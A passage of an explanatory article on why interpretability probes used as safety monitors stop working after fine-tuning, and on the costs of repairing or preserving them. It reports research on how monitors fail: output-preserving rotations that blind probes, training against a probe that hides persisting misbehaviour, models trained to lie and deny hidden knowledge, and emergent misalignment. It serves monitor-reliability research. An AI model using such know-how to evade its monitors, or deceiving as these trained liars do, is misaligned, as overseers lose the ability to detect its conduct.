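# Keeping an interpretability probe predictive during training: methods and costs

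## What does it mean to read a concept from a model's activations?

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Developers use probes as monitors. Google, for example, runs them on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main advantage, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), is that the model already computes these numbers to answer the user, so the only extra cost is running the probe. Having a second language model of similar ability check every conversation could double the cost.

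A probe is fitted to one version of a model, but developers keep training their models. Each round of training changes the activations the probe reads, so the probe can stop working even when the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally. One proposed remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the concept becomes harder to read.

### Activations and directions

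A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. The result is called the residual stream, the running sum of all previous layers' outputs (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). An activation is the vector at one layer for one token or input. In the four base models Tsatsos studied, each activation had between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

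A concept such as "harmful" often shows up as a direction in the activations rather than as any single one of those numbers. Subtracting the average activation over many harmless prompts from the average over many harmful ones gives a vector that points from the harmless activations towards the harmful ones. Researchers call this the difference-of-means direction.

A prompt has many tokens, so building a probe requires choosing which tokens' activations to use and how to combine them. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while the simplest probe in the Gemini work averages over all of them. The choice can change which direction the probe finds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared directions obtained at the same layer from the last token and from a maximum over all tokens, and found them nearly perpendicular.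 Deleting the last-token direction left the others almost intact. A probe therefore finds a direction that separates the examples under one method of combining activations, which doesn't establish that the model represents the concept there.

### The probe's score

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The score is the sum of each number in h times its weight, plus b. If activations had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then h = (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and h = (0, 1) would score −2.

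To find the weights w and b, a researcher runs prompts with known labels through the model, records the activations, and fits a logistic regression, a standard method that pushes scores up for positive examples and down for negative ones. A score of zero corresponds to an estimated probability of one half that the example is positive. The fitting needs little data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that 100 labelled examples per class were enough in each of 12 models.

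The score depends only on the part of h that lies along w, so training can shift activations a long way in any perpendicular direction without changing the score. But even a modest shift along w can push every example across the decision boundary.

A linear probe can also miss a concept that the activation encodes. Suppose a concept is present exactly when two numbers in the activation have the same sign. No flat boundary separates the cases where the concept is present from those where it is absent, but a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network that takes h as its input, can learn the rule. Whether a concept is readable therefore depends on the kind of probe.

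High accuracy can also mislead because the probe may have learned vocabulary rather than the concept. Tsatsos checked this by training a second classifier on the prompt text alone. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests deliberately use alarming words, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the measure defined below, compared with 0.73 for the text classifier. On a second set from other sources, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier, and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A training method that keeps such a probe working would also preserve this error.

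### Counting pairs: the AUROC

The usual measure of a probe's predictiveness is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The prompt at 0.9 beats all three harmless ones, and so does the prompt at 0.7. The prompt at 0.4 beats two and loses to the 0.6. Eight pairs out of nine are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half a pair, as in the formula that *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses:

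AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all six scores leaves it at 8/9, but a monitor that raises an alarm above 0.5 would now flag everything. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second set. A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the strict thresholds a busy service needs, since even a 1% false alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. A probe may therefore need a new threshold after training even if its AUROC stays high.

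### How further training changes a model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to assign higher probability to responses from another source. Full fine-tuning updates every weight.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation in *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at the first step. After that, the added term feeds into the layer's output, so the model's activations can change even though W₀ stays frozen.

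In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring rule or another model assigns each a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The source of the training text affects how much the model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and models, and the models lost more of their earlier abilities with supervised fine-tuning.

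A regulariser is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. The total becomes the task loss plus λ times the regulariser, where λ sets how strongly the extra term counts. The most common regulariser in reinforcement learning for language models is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

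The sum runs over all possible outcomes y. For example, with only two possible next tokens, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5, while the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Without the KL term, training may exploit errors in the reward. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. A KL term used as a penalty is a behaviour anchor. It compares output probabilities, not activations. A readability penalty is also a regulariser,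 but it is computed directly from the activations.

### Concepts in the input and concepts in the model's conduct

Checking whether a probe still works after training requires correctly labeled examples, which are harder to get for some concepts than for others.

Whether a request should be labelled harmful depends only on the request, so the same labelled prompts can be used for the original model and every successor. For example, XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", and training a model doesn't change which one deserves a refusal.

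Lying is something the model itself does. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines it as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. Training might instead have changed its belief, or taught it to make the claim without any belief about the sky's color. The output is the same in each case, so a dataset's "lie" label may have been correct before training but not after it.

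Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this difficulty affects most existing tests of deception detectors, since the labels depend on claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Prompting can cause the problem as well as training, because an instruction meant to induce a lie can apparently change what the model takes to be true. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then built 13 of their own, whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One such model reasons that the user is female, uses that in a French translation, and denies knowing it when asked. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the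 accuracies on lies and on honest statements) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies induced by prompts, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars, where guessing would score 0.50.

Harmful text in the model's own answers falls somewhere in between. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that score an answer token by token as the model writes it. A reader can judge whether an answer is harmful without any theory of the model's beliefs, so the labels on a stored collection of answers stay valid, and developers can run the collection through each new version of the model. But the new version may write quite different answers from those in the collection. Probes on answers also track something different from probes on requests. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so a developer who wants harmful answers gone still wants harmful requests to be readable from its activations.

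### Five levels of monitoring

Whether we can still monitor a concept after training has changed a model depends on how much of the original linear monitor may change. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of permitted change in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire.

| Level | Monitor after training | What stays fixed |
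|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original probe, unchanged | Direction, type of probe, layer, model |
| L2 | A new linear probe | Type of probe, layer, model |
| L3 | A new nonlinear probe | Layer, model |
| L4 | A new probe at another layer | Model |
| L5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | Nothing |

Results at different levels can differ sharply for the same model. In one experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues found that the original probe's AUROC dropped from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a new linear probe on the same trained model reached 0.84 to 0.86. Harmfulness was still readable at L2 but close to unreadable at L1. Someone who checked only the refitted probe would have reported that little was wrong, even though the deployed probe no longer worked as a monitor.

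A second case, from an image model, shows the difference between the next two levels. The task was to classify birds photographed against land or water, and the team applied LEACE, a technique that removes a concept from a layer by making the average activations with and without it equal. At that layer, the original direction detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. The background information was still present at the edited layer, but linear probes could not read it there, so testing only L1 and L2 would have wrongly suggested that it was gone.

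L5 is a different sort of evidence because it comes from a separate model that judges the text. That model may be a good safeguard, but its success is not evidence of what the trained model represents internally.

The claim that a concept is "still monitorable" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a level. It could mean that the existing probe still works, or that a researcher with new labels and a free choice of layer and classifier could train another one. The difference is largest for concepts about the model's own conduct. Refitting a probe for harmful requests takes a few hundred prompts whose labels are already known, while refitting one for lies requires establishing again what the new model believes.

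L1 is therefore the level worth trying to protect. The main question is whether a developer can keep training a model so that the original probe, applied unchanged, still separates examples with the concept from those without it. A related question is how much this would reduce task performance and trust in the probe, and how much computation it would require.

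## Why does ordinary training make a working probe fail, and can it be repaired afterwards?

Ordinary training minimises a task loss that depends only on the model's outputs, and many internal representations can produce the same outputs. If training rotates the activations at one layer and adjusts the later layers to match, the model's answers stay the same. But the probe is not updated, so it still reads the old direction.

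Training can move a model's representation so that a probe loses accuracy even though the concept is still readable. This is called probe drift. For example, the two-number probe from the previous section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, gave (3, 1) a score of 4 and (0, 1) a score of −2. Suppose the first point is a harmful prompt and the second a harmless one, and training rotates every activation by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The harmful prompt moves to (−1, 3) and scores −6, while the harmless one moves to (−1, 0) and scores −3. The two points are as far apart as before, but the probe now ranks them backwards. A new probe with w = (1, 2) and the same b would score them 4 and −2 again.

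Real training changes activations in more complicated ways than a single rotation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked these changes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. During reinforcement learning, the overlap between the features active in the trained model and those active in the base model fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716, with the largest changes in the last layers. These figures don't measure damage to probes, because features can change without affecting a particular probe.

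### Frozen probes after twelve kinds of update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the damage directly. Duan trained linear probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and tested them again after each update. The probes read the last token of the prompt at six layers and covered four concepts:

- harmful requests
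- personal information in the text
- unsafe as opposed to safe requests in XSTest (the "refusal" monitor)
- high-stakes situations, which Duan wrote from synthetic templates

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Three of these were available only for Qwen. The other seven updates involved fine-tuning. Duan trained three low-rank adapters, for general instruction following, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information from text, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged permanently into the weights. The seventh, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantised model. In total, Duan compared AUROC before and after an update 2,520 times, using six layers and five probes per layer, each fitted to a different random subsample.

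Quantisation did little harm. The median loss was between 0.002 and 0.006 depending on the type, at most 3.3% of probes lost 0.05 or more, and none fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. Fine-tuning did far more harm. With ordinary adapters, the median loss was about 0.037 and 43% of probes lost 0.05 or more. With QLoRA, the median loss was about 0.057 and 54% of probes lost that much. About one probe in seven was below 0.70 after fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to reproduce the original model's computation, while fine-tuning can move the activations.

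The damage also depended heavily on the concept. The table gives Duan's results for each monitor across all twelve updates. Recall is the share of positive examples the monitor catches, measured at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of negative examples.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
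|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% | 0% |

These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning because they include quantisation, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops. Duan's counts therefore imply that at least 82% of the personal-information probes lost 0.05 or more after fine-tuning, and that 43% of them ended below 0.70. The high-stakes monitor's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its median recall at a strict threshold fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

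Duan suggests two possible reasons why the personal-information probes were weak. First, the probes detect a narrow surface feature, which may lie along directions that training easily shifts. Second, one of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles personal information. But the refusal monitor stayed fairly stable even after safety fine-tuning, so training on a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

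All of these probes read the prompt. In a smaller check on 12 cases, Duan found that probes reading the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes reading the prompt. Monitors that read a model's responses may therefore degrade more than the main results suggest.

A developer can partly predict which probes will fail. Duan trained predictors on facts available before retesting, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations. The predictors ranked probes by how much they would degrade, and these rankings had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual ones, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for the best simple lookup of past averages. The advantage held for types of update absent from the training data but nearly vanished for an unseen model, where the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64. The predictions are good enough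 to decide which probes to check first, but Duan still recommends retesting after any fine-tuning.

The number of comparisons makes this evidence look broader than it is. Merging an adapter leaves the weight change the same, so the main fine-tuning results come from only four distinct adapters per model, eight in total. None involved full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Evidence from other models and concepts

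In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated part of the test on the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They used XSTest probes and fine-tuned the models on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The original probes' AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.098 on average, while quantisation alone lowered it by at most 0.036.

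This supports Duan's contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning but not the stability of the refusal monitor, which used the same prompts. Part of the gap comes from how the results were summarised. Duan's median of 0.005 includes the quantised models and gives little weight to a few badly affected layers, while Bakker and Louizos report averages for fine-tuning alone. The adapters and their training data also differed. A developer should therefore retest a refusal probe even if it did well in one benchmark.

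Larger changes in training can alter a model's representation of one concept and leave another nearly unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in both, but the refusal direction differed, and the base model's refusal direction worked poorly in the trained model. The transfer tests used the directions to change the models' behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about probes.

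A truth probe that still works on plain factual statements after training can get worse at other distinctions. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes to unmodified models, then applied them unchanged after training the models on about 40,000 synthetic documents. The documents described an invented company and its AI model, which had an unusual trait such as a strong concern for animal welfare. On Qwen3-14B, the probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.968 on plain factual statements, but their AUROC for separating real entities from fictional and made-up ones fell from 0.844 to 0.649. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the latter fell only from 0.843 to 0.819.

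The training also changed what the models treated as real, so probe drift may not fully explain the failure. When Nutter and colleagues asked Qwen directly, the average probability it gave to made-up entities being real rose from about 6% to 60%. A truth probe that tracked this change correctly would also separate real from made-up entities less well. Yet Llama's answers shifted by a similar amount, from 21% to 71%, and its probe barely changed. We can't tell from these figures whether a belief changed or a representation moved. They do show that checking an old probe on easy examples can miss a large failure on harder ones.

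### What kind of movement breaks a probe?

If training only rotated activations, a failed probe would be easy to repair. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on small models with eight layers and 256 numbers per activation. The models were trained from scratch on synthetic stories built from templates, so Dingeto knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all three runs, probes matched to one stage of training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps.

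The new model's activations still contained the information the probes needed. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the old and new models and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from one set of activations to the other. About 7,000 unlabelled pairs were enough to restore the probes' original performance in all nine cases tested, some of which were transfers between separately trained models.

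Dingeto then restricted the map to find out what kind of change it had to undo. A pure rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Changes confined to one or four independent directions recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery needed a non-orthogonal change, which stretches or skews the space. That change had to have a rank of about 16 to 64, meaning that it acted along that many independent directions out of 256.

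Correcting only the probe's own direction would therefore not have been enough. But only one of the three pairs in this breakdown compared earlier and later stages of the same model, while the other two compared models trained from different random starting points. Models this small, trained from scratch, may also drift much faster than a large pretrained model given a light adapter, so neither the 1,500 steps nor the rank should serve as a rule for deployed systems.

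### Refitting with labels

The direct repair is to fit a new probe to the trained model's activations on the original prompts whose labels still apply, then set a new threshold on held-out examples.

Duan refitted probes in 42 cases, and the median refitted probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. This is the best evidence that the fine-tuning in that benchmark mostly moved the concepts rather than erasing them. A median doesn't rule out individual cases where the concept became harder to read.

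### Realigning without labels

Realignment keeps the original probe and translates the new activations into the form it expects. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, run a set of unlabelled prompts through the old model and store the activations h at the probe's layer.
2. After training, run the same prompts through the new model and record the activations h′.
3. Find the matrix A and vector c that bring Ah′ + c as close as possible to h, for example by minimising the average squared distance.
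4. From then on, pass each new activation through this map before applying the original probe.

The stored data are small. For example, 7,000 activations of 3,584 numbers each take about 50 megabytes at two bytes per number. One map can also serve every probe at the same layer, since fitting it doesn't depend on the concept being probed.

In the rotation example, the map turns the activations back by a quarter circle, so (−1, 3) returns to (3, 1) and scores 4 again. In general, the realigned score is:

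s = w · (Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + (w · c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new activations, with weights Aᵀw (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged) and a new constant. The developer can compute the new weights once, so realignment adds no computation at run time. Because the result is still a linear probe, it can't outperform the best linear probe that could be trained with labels. On the five-level scale from the previous section, realignment produces an L2 monitor without using labels.

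A least-squares fit gives the same result as training a new probe using the old probe's scores on the old model as labels.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of monitor, update, layer and probe. The original probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70, which is a lenient criterion. The AUROCs are more convincing. The personal-information probes started at 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. The harmfulness probes started at 0.951 and returned to between 0.954 and 0.958. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from matching the same prompts across the two models.

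Bakker and Louizos avoid much of the need for repair by changing the probe's input. They describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, and fit the probe to those angles. When they joined the activations from six layers before measuring the angles, the probes lost 0.001 to 0.042 AUROC after fine-tuning, compared with 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes.

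The anchors alone don't explain this, because versions that used a single layer scored up to 0.130 lower than ordinary probes on the larger model. Joining the layers seems to matter a great deal, and the ordinary probes in the comparison each read only one layer.

### Does repair make preservation unnecessary?

Repairing the probe after training may be enough for many monitors. If the concept is in the prompt and the developer finishes training before deployment, refitting or realigning the probe takes little work and has worked well in tests so far. Repair also leaves the training objective unchanged, so it can't reduce task performance or push the model towards an unnatural representation. A penalty that protects the original probe is therefore only worth adding if it has a benefit that repair lacks.

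Keeping a probe predictive during training may protect against actual loss of information, whereas later repair can only recover what the new activations still contain. Dingeto found that an objective that pulled activations towards their own reconstructions made even freshly fitted probes fail, so realignment had nothing to recover. Ordinary fine-tuning did not have this effect in most of Duan's cases, but a developer can't rule it out in advance, and by the time a refitted probe fails, the training that caused the loss is over.

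A label-free translation can fail even when the target model contains the information the probe needs. Bakker and Louizos took anchor-based probes that predict whether a maths solution will be correct and transferred them from other models to GPT-OSS-20B. The transferred probes scored 0.52 to 0.53, while probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79. Moving between unrelated models is a much bigger change than fine-tuning one, so this result may not apply to ordinary updates. But it shows that a developer needs some labelled examples to check a realigned probe, even though fitting the map requires none.

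Realignment copies the old probe's mistakes, such as flagging harmless prompts that contain alarming words. It also depends on the prompts used to fit the map. A set with few harmful requests, or none like those that users send after an update, gives little information about how the activations for such requests moved.

These problems are worse for concepts about the model's own conduct. Suppose fine-tuning has made the model from the previous section believe that the sky is green, so it is mistaken rather than lying when it says so. The old model, given the same text, still represents the claim as false. Realignment treats the old activations as correct, so it pushes the new score towards a belief the new model no longer holds. Refitting avoids this only with fresh labels that reflect what the new model believes. None of Duan's four monitors covers this kind of concept, so the repair results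 provide little evidence about it.

A readability penalty only partly avoids the difficulty, because it also needs correctly labeled examples during training. If the model's beliefs change during training, a penalty computed on old labels could preserve the wrong distinction. The penalty helps here only when the developer has examples whose labels training is unlikely to change.

Repairing a probe also leaves it unreliable between repairs. A probe that has drifted still produces a score for every input, so the drift can go unnoticed. This matters little if the developer repairs the probe after updating the model and before releasing it. But a developer watching for deception or other misconduct during a long training run would have to choose how often to retest and realign the probe without knowing how quickly it is failing. Dingeto concludes that anyone using probes on a model still in training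 needs an explicit recalibration procedure.

When training uses the probe's own score, a frozen probe's score can fall while the undesired behaviour persists, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns. A later section covers this problem. Even when training doesn't use the score, a probe repaired every 1,000 steps could miss what it was built to detect for much of each interval.

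## Is keeping a probe predictive the same as keeping the model's behaviour fixed?

A behaviour anchor, a standard tool for limiting what training changes, keeps the model's output probabilities near those of a reference model. It doesn't guarantee that probes keep working, because a model can produce exactly the same outputs after its probe has failed. An anchor therefore can't be relied on to replace a separate readability penalty. A model's behaviour can also change completely while a probe's scores stay the same.

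### The same outputs from rotated activations

Suppose a weight matrix W reads the activation h and computes Wh. Let Q be a rotation matrix. Multiplying by its transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so QᵀQ = I. Now change the model in two places:

h′ = Qh
W′ = WQᵀ

The next step of the computation receives W′h′ = WQᵀQh = Wh, as before. Everything after that is also the same, so the KL divergence from the original model is zero on every prompt. But the original probe now computes w · Qh + b, the score it would have given the old activations if its weights had been Qᵀw, and Qᵀw may be unrelated to the concept.

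*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers allow this change if the same rotation Q applies from the first layer's input to the final output. Each block adds its update to the residual stream, so both must be rotated in the same way. Every matrix that writes to the stream becomes QW, and every matrix that reads from it becomes WQᵀ. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, inside a block, the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinear step and the writing matrix restores it afterwards.

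Transformers also normalise activations between blocks, which limits the choice of Q. RMSNorm, a common method, divides each activation by its length. Rotations don't change lengths, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result, which isn't true of stretching or skewing. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the activation's numbers, which most rotations would disrupt. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by first moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

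Rotating a single layer is harder. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) inserts rotations into the skip connections, the paths that carry the residual stream past each block. Ordinary fine-tuning can't insert anything there, so it could only approximate a local rotation by having one block write a change into the stream and a later block remove it.

Engineers already use the full rotation for other purposes. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they run well with 4-bit numbers, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses a secret rotation to protect users' inputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists rotation among the changes an adversary could make to a model's weights without altering its outputs. Anyone who rotates a monitored model also needs to replace the probe's weights w with Qw, which restores every score exactly.

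Nothing in fine-tuning specifically favours an exact rotation, and Dingeto's tests suggest that real drift also involves stretching and skewing. But a rotation changes neither the task loss nor the value of a behaviour anchor, so neither term prevents it.

### How far the AUROC falls

Suppose a probe's scores average +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the activations have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe's AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

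Turning the probe's direction by an angle θ shrinks the gap between the averages, as the original probe sees it, to 2 cos θ. The noise is the same in every direction, so it doesn't change, and the formula becomes:

AUROC = Φ(√2 cos θ)

| Angle | Gap seen by the original probe | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
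| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

A random rotation would almost always give a result close to the last row. Each activation has 3,584 numbers, so the cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated copy is typically about 0.02, which gives an AUROC of about 0.51.

When the change isn't a pure rotation, the angle is a poor guide to how much the probe has degraded. Suppose training leaves the averages at +1 and −1 along the probe but also moves each of them 1.2 units away from the centre, in opposite directions, along a perpendicular line. The difference-of-means direction has turned by 50 degrees, yet the original probe still has an AUROC of 0.92. A refitted probe would reach 0.99. In one of the harmfulness runs by Fel and colleagues, described in a later section, the direction turned by about as much and the original probe also stayed predictive. So a developer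 needs to retest the probe rather than rely on how far the concept's direction has moved.

### New behaviour with unchanged scores

A probe at layer 17 depends only on the layers up to 17. If training changes only the layers above it, for example through adapters on those layers, the probe's input activations and scores stay the same for the same text. The model may still have learned to comply with requests that it used to refuse. A probe for harmful requests would still flag them, while a behaviour anchor would register a large change.

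For probes that read the model's answers, this guarantee covers only stored answers, not the new ones that the retrained model writes.

Behaviour and the original probe can therefore change in any combination:

| Behaviour | Original probe | How it can happen | What would reveal a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly unchanged | Works | Quantisation, in most of Duan's tests | Little to reveal |
| Unchanged | Fails | A rotation of the whole residual stream that the weights undo | Retesting the probe |
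| Changed | Works | Training only the layers above the probe | Comparing outputs |
| Changed | Fails | Fine-tuning, in many of Duan's tests | Either check |

### What a behaviour anchor constrains

A behaviour anchor lets the activations change as long as the output probabilities stay the same. It also directly constrains the model's behaviour only on a chosen set of texts.

An anchor computed on the training examples works against the task loss, because it penalises the output changes that the task loss rewards. Computing the anchor on separate, general prompts interferes less with the task, but then it only covers behaviour that those prompts bring out.

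Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example, and tests on ordinary prompts can miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts the original case, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. The paper examines common remedies, such as further training on harmless data. Models treated this way behaved well on simple questions but misbehaved again when the questions contained cues from the original training context. These experiments didn't test anchors, but an anchor computed only on simple questions would barely penalise a model like this.

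### What anchoring costs in learning

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) compared several ways of preventing emergent misalignment during training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful examples, covering code, law, medicine and security. They then asked the model 24 general questions and had another language model judge the answers.

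They tested five main defences:

- **KL anchor:** a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the training examples themselves
- **Activation anchor (LDIFS):** a penalty on the squared distance between the new and original activations at every fifth layer
- **Persona vector:** adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way
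- **Inoculation prompt:** telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that the bad behaviour becomes tied to the instruction
- **Selected safe data:** mixing in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models find them much less likely than the original model does

A good defence should prevent misbehaviour on general questions without stopping the model from learning what its training data teaches. For this reason, Kaczér and colleagues counted harmful answers within the trained subject as successful learning. They also fine-tuned the model on two harmless tasks, answering questions in Faroese and solving algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. The table averages the misalignment results over the four harmful datasets and the algebra results over the three levels with swapped operators. All figures are percentages.

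| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Correct, swapped algebra | Correct, Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL anchor | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Activation anchor | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

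The KL anchor removed more than 90% of the general misalignment, but it also nearly halved what the model learned from the harmful data. With the anchor, the model learned nothing on the swapped algebra task. Kaczér and colleagues attribute this to how far the new rules depart from the ones the model already follows. The anchor didn't impair learning in Faroese, where the model had scored zero before training, so a task doesn't become unlearnable just because it is new to the model. The researchers leave open how often the anchor would impair learning on real tasks.

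In a smaller experiment, the team varied the anchor's strength while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. Without an anchor, training raised the model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With anchors of strength 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, its final accuracy was 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%. The strongest anchor therefore left the model slightly worse than before training.

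Most figures in the table come from single runs, so small differences between defences mean little. The failure on the swapped algebra is too large to be noise, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B showed a similar pattern on the harmful datasets.

The activation anchor is the closest of these methods to a readability penalty, and it made almost no difference to behaviour at any strength tested. That could mean behaviour changed with little change in the activations, or that the penalty was too weak to keep the activations from changing. The comparison measured behaviour rather than probes, so it doesn't show which explanation is right or whether a probe would have stayed predictive.

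A KL anchor is a poor choice for a developer who only wants to keep a probe working, because it can block useful learning and still allow changes that break the probe.

### Expressing a concept and relying on it

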